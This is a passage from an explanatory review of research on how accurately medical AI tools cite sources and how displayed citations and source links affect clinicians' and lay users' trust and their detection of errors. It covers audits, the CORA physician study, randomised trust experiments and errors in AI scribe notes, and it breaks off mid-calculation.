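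*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used an automated system called SourceCheckup to test seven language models on 800 medical questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of responses, and sometimes contradicted them. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement.

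*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same work, describes the procedure as used on five earlier models and 1,200 questions. GPT-4 wrote each question from a page on the Mayo Clinic's website for patients, UpToDate (a reference work for physicians) or a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. The model under test answered and listed its sources. GPT-4 then split the answer into separate statements, and software downloaded the sources. GPT-4 compared every statement with every source. It counted a statement as supported if any source in the response supported it. This rule is generous, because a physician who opened only the source next to a statement might not find the evidence.

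| Model in the preprint | Links that worked | Statements supported | Responses fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 without search | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Because GPT-4 judged the citations, including its own, the researchers compared its verdicts with those of three US-licensed doctors on 284 pairs. GPT-4's verdicts matched the doctors' majority view on 88.0% of pairs, while the doctors agreed with one another on 85.2% on average. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements from GPT-4 with web search that the system had marked as unsupported, and agreed that 105 were unsupported. The system's verdicts therefore seem about as reliable as a doctor's, which are evidently imperfect too.

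Web search almost eliminated dead links but left many statements unsupported, partly because GPT-4 with search gave no sources in more than 20% of its responses. If those responses were of average length, they contained about two-thirds of its unsupported statements, and only about 13% of statements in the other responses lacked support. This difference matters because a clinician can see immediately that a source is missing, but has to read a cited source to find out that it doesn't support the statement.

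Support also varied with the type of question. The sources cited by GPT-4 with search fully supported close to 80% of its responses to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only around 30% of its responses to questions from the Reddit forum. A clinician's question about a patient with several illnesses may be more like the open-ended forum questions than like a question that a single reference page can answer.

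### Fabrication rates and the 47.8% figure

All the models tested in these studies are now old, and the highest rates of fabricated references come from the earliest ones. *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of early language models which found that up to 50% to 80% of biomedical references were fabricated. Rates have fallen since, but they depend heavily on the model and the request. When Pastucha and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and 2025, between 0% and 26% of references were wholly false, depending on the version and the day. Even the most accurate version, ChatGPT-4.1 with web search, got every detail right in only about half of its references.

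Fabricated references seem especially likely in long lists and on new topics. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found none in cardiology when the requests were for up to ten references at a time. When the requests were for longer lists of clinical studies, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references, or 17%. All ten came after the eleventh place in a list, and nine concerned an emerging topic. Books are also a problem. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, GPT-5's citations were fully verifiable for about 62% of articles but only 36% of books in one test condition.

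Gao and colleagues' own headline result, that five AI platforms "completely failed" for 47.8% of references, sounds like a return to the early rates. The researchers took 40 articles from the *BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and gave the abstracts to free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek in the second half of 2025. They asked each platform for ten key references per article, which produced 2,000 references. (The paper's abstract leaves out *The Lancet*, so summaries may mention only three journals.)

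A reference earned one point each for a correct DOI, PubMed number and Google Scholar link, and another if the original article also cited it. References with no points were complete failures. This category includes works that do not exist, but also real, relevant papers that had wrong identifiers and that the original article did not cite. The paper does not separate the two, so the 47.8% complete failure rate is not a fabrication rate.

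Anyone who checks references by following the links would still often fail to reach the cited paper, because the published counts imply that the platforms gave a correct DOI for only 31% of references and a correct PubMed number for 19%. Complete failures ranged from 11.2% for Grok to 78.5% for Gemini. The researchers saw no sign that asking the platforms to confirm the details helped.

### Audits of newer models

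Audits published in 2026 suggest that citations that do not support the answer are now a bigger problem than fabricated ones, at least for systems that search. *OpenBioRQ* found that nearly all citations existed for every model except GLM-5.1. An AI judge compared 4,649 real citations from three models with the statements they accompanied. Only 37.4% fully supported the statement, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% did not support it at all. With a different AI judge, the last figure was 10.6%, so the exact rate depends on the judge.

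Agnoli and colleagues tested Google's overviews in September 2026 on 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a benchmark of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They estimated that cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations (95% CI, 45.3 to 68.6), after correcting for a classifier that was stricter than human readers. Of all the sentences and headings in the overviews, 20.8% were factual statements with no citation. Counting these as unsupported, as SourceCheckup did, would lower the share of supported statements to about 40%. The overviews cited nothing for 17.6% of high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones.

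A faithful answer can still rest on a poor source. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models with web search, which answered questions from 28 online communities in fields from medicine to programming. Of these citations, 30.6% misrepresented their source and 27.1% led to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations led to unsuitable sources, but 42.3% misrepresented their source. A Claude Haiku model misrepresented sources less often (12.3%) but cited unsuitable ones more often (30.1%). For most models, unsuitable sources were nearly twice as common in high-stakes subjects as in others.

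Zhang and colleagues tested 14 recent models under almost ideal conditions. They wrote 222 questions from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, gave each model sections of the guidelines, and told it to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Most models did so for more than 90% of their claims, but the quotations fully supported only 13.2% to 78.3% of claims, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 reached 75.6%, while Claude Opus 5 reached only 37.1%, although it attached exact quotations to 98.0% of its claims. Direct contradictions were extremely rare. Most quotations that didn't fully support a claim left out a detail, as with the starting week for aspirin.

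Newer models do not necessarily have lower error rates. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Med-V1* that GPT-5 made more claims than GPT-4o with a similar rate of unsupported ones, so its answers contained more unsupported claims. The citation format they requested also strongly affected how many citations were valid. Human authors make citation errors too. Jin and colleagues ran their checking model on clinical practice guidelines, reviewed 100 of the citations it flagged, and judged a significant proportion to be genuine misattributions, many about the effects of treatment.

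### Clinical reference products

Products made for clinicians can avoid some of these problems by searching only medical literature. Daniel Nadler, chief executive of OpenEvidence, calls it a search engine that always provides sources, according to Martyniuk and McNeil's review. Independent tests support the narrower claim that its references are real. *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability* compared six tools on writing about eye disease, and OpenEvidence was the only one whose citations were all accurate and complete.

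In March 2025, Masanneck and colleagues put their 130 neurology questions to OpenEvidence as well as Perplexity. OpenEvidence never cited a non-professional source, and neurologists rated 82.5% of its answers correct, about the same as for the better versions of Perplexity searching the open web. More than one in six of OpenEvidence's answers were still inaccurate or wrong, despite their respectable references.

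Neither result measures how often the cited article supports the sentence next to it. The neurologists rated the answers and the type of source, but a citation can be accurate and complete without supporting the statement it accompanies. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that OpenEvidence helped to run, recorded which answers physicians preferred, including on source quality, but did not check statements against sources. A hospital choosing such a product would do well to ask how often the cited sources support the statements in answers to its own clinicians' questions.

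### Whether an unsupporting citation means a wrong answer

Citations can help clinicians detect errors only if they fail more often when the answer is wrong. Agnoli and colleagues found almost no sign of this. The share of supported statements in an overview was nearly uncorrelated (0.01) with its score for accuracy and completeness on the physicians' criteria. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them (40.4% and 39.2% of the available points).

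The comparison is weaker evidence against citations than it seems. About 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for missing content, and citation support can only be measured for statements the answer contains. The classifier also disagreed with human readers on about one statement in five, which could hide a weak relationship between citation support and accuracy. Because the researchers compared whole answers, the result doesn't show whether false statements have worse citations than true ones in the same answer.

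In Zhang and colleagues' study, an AI judge searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read and found full evidence for about three-quarters of the claims that the attached quotations had not fully supported. A physician who treated every incomplete quotation as an error would therefore reject much sound advice. An incomplete quotation is a reason to look further in the guideline, which takes time.

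An answer can also be wrong even though every citation supports its statement. In the Fabry case, the model could have cited an excellent article for each of its true statements about Sjögren's disease, scored 100% on both measures and still given the wrong diagnosis. The articles might still help a physician who read beyond the supporting sentences, because Sjögren's usually begins in middle age and this man's pain began in childhood.

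## How displayed citations change clinicians' decisions

Clinicians can catch an AI error through a citation only if they read the cited passage and use it to question the AI's answer. In a 2026 dermatology study, Chanda and colleagues recorded how physicians judged each citation and what they decided afterwards.

### The CORA study

The researchers built a retrieval-augmented system called CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), which searched European dermatology guidelines and a standard textbook. One language model checked whether the retrieved passages were enough to answer the question and, if not, rewrote the search, for up to three rounds. A second model, Llama-4 Scout, read the ten best passages, selected an answer and listed the passages it had used.

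Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, took part. All but three had finished specialist training, and 20 had practised for at least ten years since. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. For every question, the physician first chose an answer alone. The screen then showed CORA's answer with up to five cited passages, and the physician had to mark whether each passage supported that answer. The physician could then keep or change the first answer. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers and citations would be wrong.

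The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by always copying its answers.

Overall, physicians adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had initially been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had initially been right. Both rates depended heavily on how the physicians had judged the citations.

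| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, they gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases if they saw support for CORA's answer, and in 2 of 25 if nothing seemed to support it.

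A careful physician can make this mistake. In the invented Fabry case, a physician could honestly judge that an accurate textbook passage on Sjögren's disease supports the incorrect diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues describe the same problem in their results. Physicians did not reliably distinguish sources that contained the evidence needed for a correct answer from sources that only concerned the right disease or drug.

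Judging from the counts, the physician and CORA were both wrong at first in another 44 decisions, and none of these ended with the right answer. In 21 of them, the physician had found no support for CORA's answer in any citation. A poor citation can warn a physician against the AI's answer, but a physician who doesn't know the right answer still has to find it.

### How good an alarm a missing citation is

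A physician who finds nothing in the cited passages to support an answer could treat that as an alarm. To see how well such an alarm would work, we can use the 192 questions that three physicians each rated. Chanda and colleagues counted an answer as supported if at least two of the three found a supportive citation. The published percentages imply these numbers:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
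|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (no alarm) | 143 | 11 | 154 |
| Not supported (alarm) | 25 | 13 | 38 |
| Total | 168 | 24 | 192 |

The alarm sounds for 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) and 25 of the 168 right ones (15%). The chance that an answer is wrong is 12.5% overall, 34% when the alarm sounds and 7% when it doesn't. Because there are so few wrong answers, the 54% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 72%.

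This signal is stronger than those from most of the aids described so far. Its AUROC is about 0.70, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for the heatmap measure that Chapagai and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough because the tasks are very different.

A physician at work does not have two colleagues to vote with, and the physicians in the study often disagreed about individual citations. The counts for all 736 decisions imply that a single physician flagged 46 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong (50%) and 122 of the 644 where it was right (19%).

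If physicians had taken CORA's answer whenever a citation seemed supportive and otherwise kept their own, they would have been right in 619 decisions (84.1%). That is slightly more than the 608 they got right, but fewer than the 644 they would have got right by always copying CORA. The rule does worse than copying because CORA was still right in 73% of the decisions where its citations seemed unsupportive, while the physicians' first answers were right in only 58% of them. An unsupportive citation is therefore a good reason to look further, but a poor reason to go back to one's first answer. Participants could not look further because the instructions ruled out textbooks, colleagues and other outside help.

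The alarm probably worked better here than it would on a clinician's own questions. The researchers used only the questions for which CORA had rated its retrieved passages sufficient, which were 45.5% of the question bank. For the other questions, the passages would presumably fit less well, and the alarm would go off for more of the correct answers.

The number of citations also matters, because a single one that seems to support the answer is enough to keep the alarm from going off. If each citation beside a wrong answer had a 30% chance of seeming to support it, independently of the others, the alarm would miss 30% of wrong answers with one citation and 83% with five. A developer who adds references to make an answer look thorough could make its errors harder to notice.

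### Whether the citations changed physicians' minds

The study's abstract describes resistance to wrong advice as falling from 92% to 34.8%. The two figures come from different decisions, grouped by the physicians' own ratings, not from measurements before and after supportive citations were added. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive or unsupportive citations, and they acknowledge that the result is observational.

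Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already half believed the answer might have read the passages generously and then switched to it, so a high rating could be a result of being persuaded rather than the cause. The researchers tried to prevent this by repeating, above every rating, that physicians should judge the support separately from whether they thought the answer was right.

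Prior opinion may still have influenced the ratings. When CORA was right, physicians who had already chosen the same answer found a supportive citation in 401 of 473 decisions (85%), compared with 121 of 171 (71%) for those who had chosen a different answer. Part of this gap may arise because the textbook is less clear on questions that physicians get wrong. But to the extent that physicians rated citations more generously when they already agreed with CORA, the 57-point difference in resistance exaggerates the influence of the citations.

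Tempting wrong answers would also exaggerate the influence of citations. If a question has two plausible options, the passages will tend to fit both, and a physician might well switch from one to the other without seeing any passage. Mistakes in the answer key would exaggerate it too. If the key was out of date and the guideline passage was right, a physician who sensibly followed the guideline would count as misled.

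The small numbers make the size of the effect uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for resistance run from 17.2% to 52.6% with a supportive citation and from 79.2% to 100% without one. They do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The intervals allow for each physician making several decisions, but not for several physicians answering the same question. Only 11 of the 192 questions combined a wrong answer with citations that most raters found supportive, so a few misleading passages could account for many of the 15 lost answers.

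The most serious gap is that every physician saw citations. Without a group that saw CORA's answers alone, we can't tell whether citations raised or lowered the overall resistance of 64.6%. If physicians would also have kept 64.6% of their right answers when shown a wrong suggestion without citations, then citations would have done no net harm, because the unsupportive ones would have protected as many right answers as the supportive ones led physicians to abandon.

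Physicians do follow wrong advice that comes without citations. In the trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, errors planted in ChatGPT's advice lowered physicians' scores, even though only about 70% of them consulted the chatbot. Chanda and colleagues point out that this advice was shown without supporting evidence. But the trial scored diagnostic reasoning as a whole, so it doesn't show how often physicians resist wrong advice when no citations are displayed.

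The rise in accuracy is open to a similar doubt, because no group reconsidered its answers without help or used a textbook or search engine in place of CORA. Participants might have made some of the 110 corrections after a second look or with any decent reference work. Retrieval did little to improve CORA's advice on this kind of question, raising Llama-4 Scout's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. It helped much more on questions from recent case reports (10.9 points), which may be closer to the unusual cases that dermatologists seek help with.

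### How ordinary use differs

Physicians in the study had to rate every passage before they could continue. In a busy clinic, many would read none of the passages and so would not notice when one failed to support the answer. The 92% resistance in the unsupportive group is probably higher than it would be in practice. The compulsory rating could also have lowered resistance in the other group, because a physician who has just clicked "Supports" may feel bound to accept the answer.

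The passages were also easier to assess than most cited works. Llama-4 Scout had highlighted the sentences relevant to the question or to any of the answer options, without knowing which option CORA had chosen. A physician with a link to a 12-page article has to find those sentences without help and will miss some of the mismatches that participants caught.

The researchers hid the name of each guideline and textbook so that ratings would depend on the text alone. If the names had been visible, a passage labelled as a European guideline would probably have been more persuasive, and physicians might have been even less likely to resist wrong answers that seemed supported. Visible names could have the opposite effect in tools that search the open web, where a shop's or blogger's name can make a physician more cautious.

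CORA also gave no written explanation, only the chosen option and the passages, so the study did not test the combination of citations and fluent prose that most clinical chatbots produce. The best evidence on that combination comes from studies of people without medical training.

### Randomised experiments with lay people

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, varied the citations at random, which Chanda and colleagues did not do. They had 303 people recruited online ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 generated the answers, which were cut to three sentences and shown with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages that a Google search had found for that answer. Others saw web addresses taken at random from earlier participants' questions, so an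 answer about the moon might cite a page about mortgages.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random citations raised it by 0.27 points less than that.

The abstract reports that citations increased trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. Together, the two estimates put trust only 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, on a ten-point scale. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so the true difference could easily be zero. The regression also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes all of these results look more certain than they are. The experiment does support the findings that citations add some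 trust and that random ones add less.

Participants rarely checked citations. They could see the web address behind a citation by moving the mouse over its number, but did so for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). They reported less trust in the answers whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues had expected this because they regard checking as a sign of distrust, but their experiment cannot show whether checking also reduces trust. If it does, the effect seems not to last much, since participants who had uncovered a random citation rated later answers no lower. Someone who finds one irrelevant reference may dismiss it as bad luck and keep trusting the system.

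The experiment did not measure whether the answers were right, so it cannot show whether citations help people reject wrong ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 US adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each participant answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of the questions wrong. Each of its responses came with or without an explanation and with or without three clickable sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

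| Shown with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. This is an unusually good result, since most of the aids described earlier moved both figures in the same direction. Explanations raised both. When participants saw both sources and an explanation, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither. If this also applies to clinicians, a chatbot that puts three paragraphs of reasoning above its references may lose much of the benefit of the references.

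The study's conditions strongly favoured sources. Kim and colleagues found that the sources were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate, so a participant who opened one beside a wrong answer had a good chance of reading something that contradicted it. Most people also get the study's questions wrong without help, and Theta was wrong far more often than a current product would be.

Participants opened at least one source in about a quarter of the tasks that offered any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they left the sources closed, and 19.5% if there were none. Most answers were therefore still wrong even when participants opened a source. Those who chose to open sources may also have been more careful in general, so opening them did not necessarily cause the higher accuracy.

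### How citations can raise trust and still expose errors

Ding and colleagues' result seems to count against citations, while Kim and colleagues found both harmful and helpful effects. When Theta was wrong, adding sources raised participants' rating of how well the response justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, and lowered the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%. But the sources also made participants less likely to accept the wrong answer.

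The likely reason is that citations influence people in two ways. A visible reference makes an answer look better founded to everyone, including people who never open it. The content of the reference affects only those who read it, and its effect depends on whether it supports the answer. In their comments, some participants said they found answers more credible just because there were links, while 45 wrote that they had departed from Theta's answer when the sources conflicted with it.

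In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people hardly ever checked the numbered citations, and those who did saw only a web address, so mostly the first effect operated and trust rose. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, enough people opened accurate pages for the second effect to outweigh the first. The CORA study forced physicians to read the citations, so its results depended mainly on what the cited passages seemed to establish. Physicians kept their own answer when the passages seemed not to support a wrong one, but reading passages that seemed to support the wrong answer did not help and perhaps made things worse.

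On this account, it matters how often wrong answers come with citations that appear to support them. In CORA, this happened in 23 of the 48 decisions (48%) in which the physician had been right and the AI wrong. If perceived support caused the whole difference in resistance, raising this share to 80% would lower resistance to wrong advice from 65% to about 46%, and reducing it to 20% would raise resistance to about 81%. These are upper estimates of the effect, because perceived support may not have caused the whole difference.

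Real clinical tools may be closer to the unfavourable end. In the audits of newer models, citations often supported only part of a statement, and Zhang and colleagues found that direct contradictions were extremely rare. Kim and colleagues' sources could often refute a wrong answer, but a wrong answer from a real tool is more likely to come with a passage that partly supports it. The system also bases its answer on the passages it retrieves, so they may well mislead a reader in the same direction.

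In the CORA study, knowing the right answer did not seem to make physicians much better at seeing that a passage failed to establish a wrong one. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had first chosen the right answer found support for CORA's answer about as often (23 of 48) as those who had not (23 of 44). The physicians in the study were mostly experienced and were answering questions in their own field. Columbia DBMI suggests that clinicians' knowledge, which lay participants lack, did protect them against written explanations.

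### Newer trials with clinicians

Other randomised studies have tested citations with clinicians, but with different outcomes. One is *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), which compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a urology chatbot with in-text references and previews of the source passages. Chanda and colleagues cite this study as an example of the belief that displayed sources invite verification. Thirty urologists assessed both chatbots on ten cancer cases. UroBot scored higher for the correctness of its recommendations (73% against 50%) and for how easily its sources could be verified (84% against 35%), and the urologists preferred it.

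Some of this gap reflects how bad ChatGPT's references were, since 28% were non-existent or outdated and 83% did not identify a specific section. UroBot's references led to the right subsection and page of the guideline, which should make checking quicker. But the trial measured ratings and preferences, which do not show whether a urologist would abandon a sound plan for a wrong recommendation. UroBot also gave better advice than ChatGPT, so the urologists' greater trust in it cannot be attributed to the references alone.

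In a larger trial, Adams, Marx and colleagues collected 7,476 trust ratings from 356 clinicians who saw AI treatment recommendations. Clinicians trusted a recommendation much more when it was broken into separate claims, each linked to a guideline document, than when it came with a more traditional explanation. This added trust could lead clinicians to accept more errors when recommendations are wrong, as may have happened with CORA's supportive-looking citations.

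Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to separate these possibilities. It would pair both right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages. It would need many more wrong answers than their own trial had. The physician was right and the AI wrong in only 48 of that trial's 736 decisions, and dividing those among the four conditions would leave about 12 in each.

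## Opening sources and tracing statements to the patient record

Outside experiments such as the CORA study, clinicians don't have to open sources, so the value of a source depends on how often they choose to open it and how long that takes.

### How often clinicians open sources

Most of the evidence on how clinicians use literature citations is self-reported. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* describes NBC's interviews with doctors about OpenEvidence. Most said they click on its sources only when a result is unexpected. This saves time and should catch errors that surprise the doctor. But in the invented Fabry case, a physician who already suspected Sjögren's disease would find the answer unsurprising and not open the references.

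Doctors are also less likely to notice errors in fields they don't know well. A surgeon, for example, might not notice a wrong dose of an antidepressant. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis of 270 million OpenEvidence queries, which found that clinicians often asked about areas outside their specialty. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) reports that 70% of surgeons' queries were about nonsurgical topics.

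Logs are better evidence than interviews, but the most detailed ones concern links to patient records. Emén, Torsvik and colleagues (2026), in *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, recorded every click by 29 physicians who each reviewed three complex patients. The records were 997 to 3,050 pages long, and the tool provided summaries with links to the original notes. On average, a review took 24 minutes and 20 seconds, and the physician opened 2.9 links, or about one every eight minutes. The physicians had no time limit and no patient waiting, so they could open even fewer links in a clinic. However, a physician had written most of the summaries, so readers had less reason to doubt them than they would an AI summary. The physicians also opened an average of 8.3 clinical notes per review, so they were reading the record, but mostly without using the links.

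Members of the public rarely open sources either. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in the overview. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) includes a user study in which ChatGPT's references got more attention than any other system's, but participants hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%.

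Surveys give much higher figures. Health professionals in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking 70% of AI-drafted documentation on average. They may overstate how much they check, but they also have more reason to closely read drafts for their own records than a chatbot's reference list. Those who trusted the tools more reported less complete checking, and those who had seen errors before reported more complete checking.

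Lack of time is probably the main obstacle to opening sources. Common Sense Family Doctor describes a study from around 2000 in which family physicians spent an average of less than two minutes looking for an answer to a clinical question. In a 2022 study, finding an answer online took more than five minutes for 32% of questions. AI search makes finding an answer faster, but two minutes is too short to read a whole article to check one sentence. If the article is behind a paywall, the physician may see only the abstract, which may not mention the dose or patient group in question.

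### How a link to the patient record is made

A link that opens the exact source sentence for a statement removes most of the searching. Some AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, provide such links. *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, a help page for the commercial scribe Abridge, explains that a clinician can select any text in the note to highlight the matching passage of the transcript, then play the original audio.

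Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe how they linked summaries of patient records to the notes behind them:

1. The software splits the original note into sentences.
2. An embedding model converts each sentence of the note and of the summary into a list of numbers, as in retrieval-augmented generation.
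3. The software compares each summary sentence with every sentence in the note it came from, using cosine similarity.
4. It links the summary sentence to the one note sentence with the highest score.
5. It classes the match as "verified" if the score is at least 0.70 and "unverified" if it is lower.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

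*similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)*

A score of 1 means the two sentences' vectors point in the same direction, but sentences with opposite meanings can also score high. "The patient is allergic to aspirin" and "The patient is not allergic to aspirin" share nearly all their words, so they might well score above the 0.70 threshold. A clinician who relies on the word "verified" instead of clicking and reading both sentences will miss the contradiction. The researchers chose the threshold by informal clinical review and did not validate it statistically.

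A language model can also create the links. *Traceable Text* (2024) used a chain of prompts to link phrases in a summary to phrases in the source. Reviewers found that wrong links arose largely from hallucinations in the summary, so a link that seems wrong may mean that the statement is wrong. In one case, the summary phrase "sore throat and cough" linked to "rhinopharyngitis" in the note. This illness often causes both symptoms, but not always, so the link showed that the summary had stated as fact symptoms that the note did not record.

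### What a link can and cannot expose

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) give an idea of the errors that links would have to expose. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to search the resulting 565 notes for errors. At least one error survived a strict review in 31.3% of notes. Two clinicians who checked separate samples upheld 32 of the 33 errors they saw. The rate depends heavily on the standard of review. It also falls to 24.8% if invented names, sexes and dates are excluded, and a scribe connected to the patient's record could have avoided some of those errors.

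The table lists four errors from Fox and colleagues' study, plus an interpreter's error, and what a link to the transcript would probably show for each. They did not test links, so the second and third columns are inferences.

| Error in the note | What the link would show | Would it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol at half the prescribed dose | The clinician allowing up to two 500 mg tablets at a time | Yes |
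| An invented aspirin allergy in a patient with chest pain | A question about allergies and an inaudible answer | Yes |
| A thumb splint recorded as applied | The clinician mentioning the splint, then replacing it with a wrist brace | Only if the reader continues past the first sentence |
| A working diagnosis of gastroenteritis left out | Nothing, because the note has no statement to click on | No |
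| A patient's symptom lost in translation | The interpreter's incomplete version | No |

The most serious gap is that source links don't reveal omissions. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed, and between 54% and 86% in four earlier audits they cite. A note can link every sentence to a correct source and still leave out a penicillin allergy. Clinicians also can't treat every unlinked passage of the transcript as an error, because a concise note can legitimately leave out facts from the consultation, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out.

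Even reading the whole transcript would not reveal every omission. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) used a language model to look for the reason each fact was missing from draft notes. Only 14.9% of these facts were in the transcript but dropped by the model that wrote the draft. Others were missing for reasons such as the transcription software garbling a word. A clinician who was in the room may remember what the patient said, but one reading a summary of a stranger's record has no such memory to compare it with.

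Checking a statement against its source also does not reveal errors that are already in the source. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated encounters with 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other carried 12. A link to the transcript would seem to confirm these errors, because the transcript contains them too. The original audio would help only a clinician who understood the patient's language.

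### How many errors clinicians miss in AI drafts

Parambath and colleagues tested their links with 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians, who gave the links a high usability score of 86 out of 100. Some said the links saved time. But the researchers didn't measure time saved or errors caught, so the result shows only that participants liked the links.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured the errors that clinicians caught. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 AI-written summaries of consultations or hospital stays and could read the full source. They highlighted important content that each summary had left out and edited the summary. For about half of the summaries, chosen at random, software flagged sentences that might be invented and source passages that the summary might have missed.

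| | No flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinicians highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Invented sentences they removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Without flags, the clinicians missed about half of the omissions and left 53% of the invented sentences unchanged, even though they had the source and their only task was to check it. Individual clinicians found 70%, 63% and 20% of omissions. The flags did not clearly help. Clinicians found more omissions with them, but the increase could be due to chance (P = .08), and they edited flagged invented sentences no more often than unflagged ones (51% against 58%). The abstract reports that 79.0% of omissions were covered with flags, but this includes omissions that the software flagged and the clinician did not highlight.

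All three clinicians were co-authors, and GPT-5 had labelled which sentences were invented and which omissions mattered. GPT-5 labelled only about 15% of the passages the clinicians highlighted as missing as omissions, so some of the errors counted as missed were probably disagreements about what was an error. The clinicians may have missed well under half of the real errors, but the share is unlikely to be small.

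Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. If all the automated findings were real, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes, but the researchers had deliberately made the automated reviewer more sensitive. However, *For the record*, a review of AI documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors often look like nonsense, whereas an invented aspirin allergy reads like any other line in the note.

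When physicians audit notes that an AI scribe helped them write, they count only the errors they notice, so their audits cannot show how many they miss. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians wrote 7,545 notes with a scribe's help and assessed 356 of them. They reported hallucinations in 11.5% of the assessed notes and omissions in 18%, according to the review *Beyond accuracy and time saved*.

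None of these studies compared the errors clinicians missed with and without source links. Bedi and colleagues' result gives some reason to doubt that links would help, because their clinicians already had the source and still missed many errors. A link would have taken them to the right sentence faster, which might have helped if they had trouble finding it, but not if they found the invented sentence believable and never thought to check it.

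### The cost of checking

A rough calculation shows why clinicians might leave links closed. The cost of finding one error is:

*minutes per error found = seconds per link ÷ (60 × share of statements that are wrong × share of those errors the reader recognises)*

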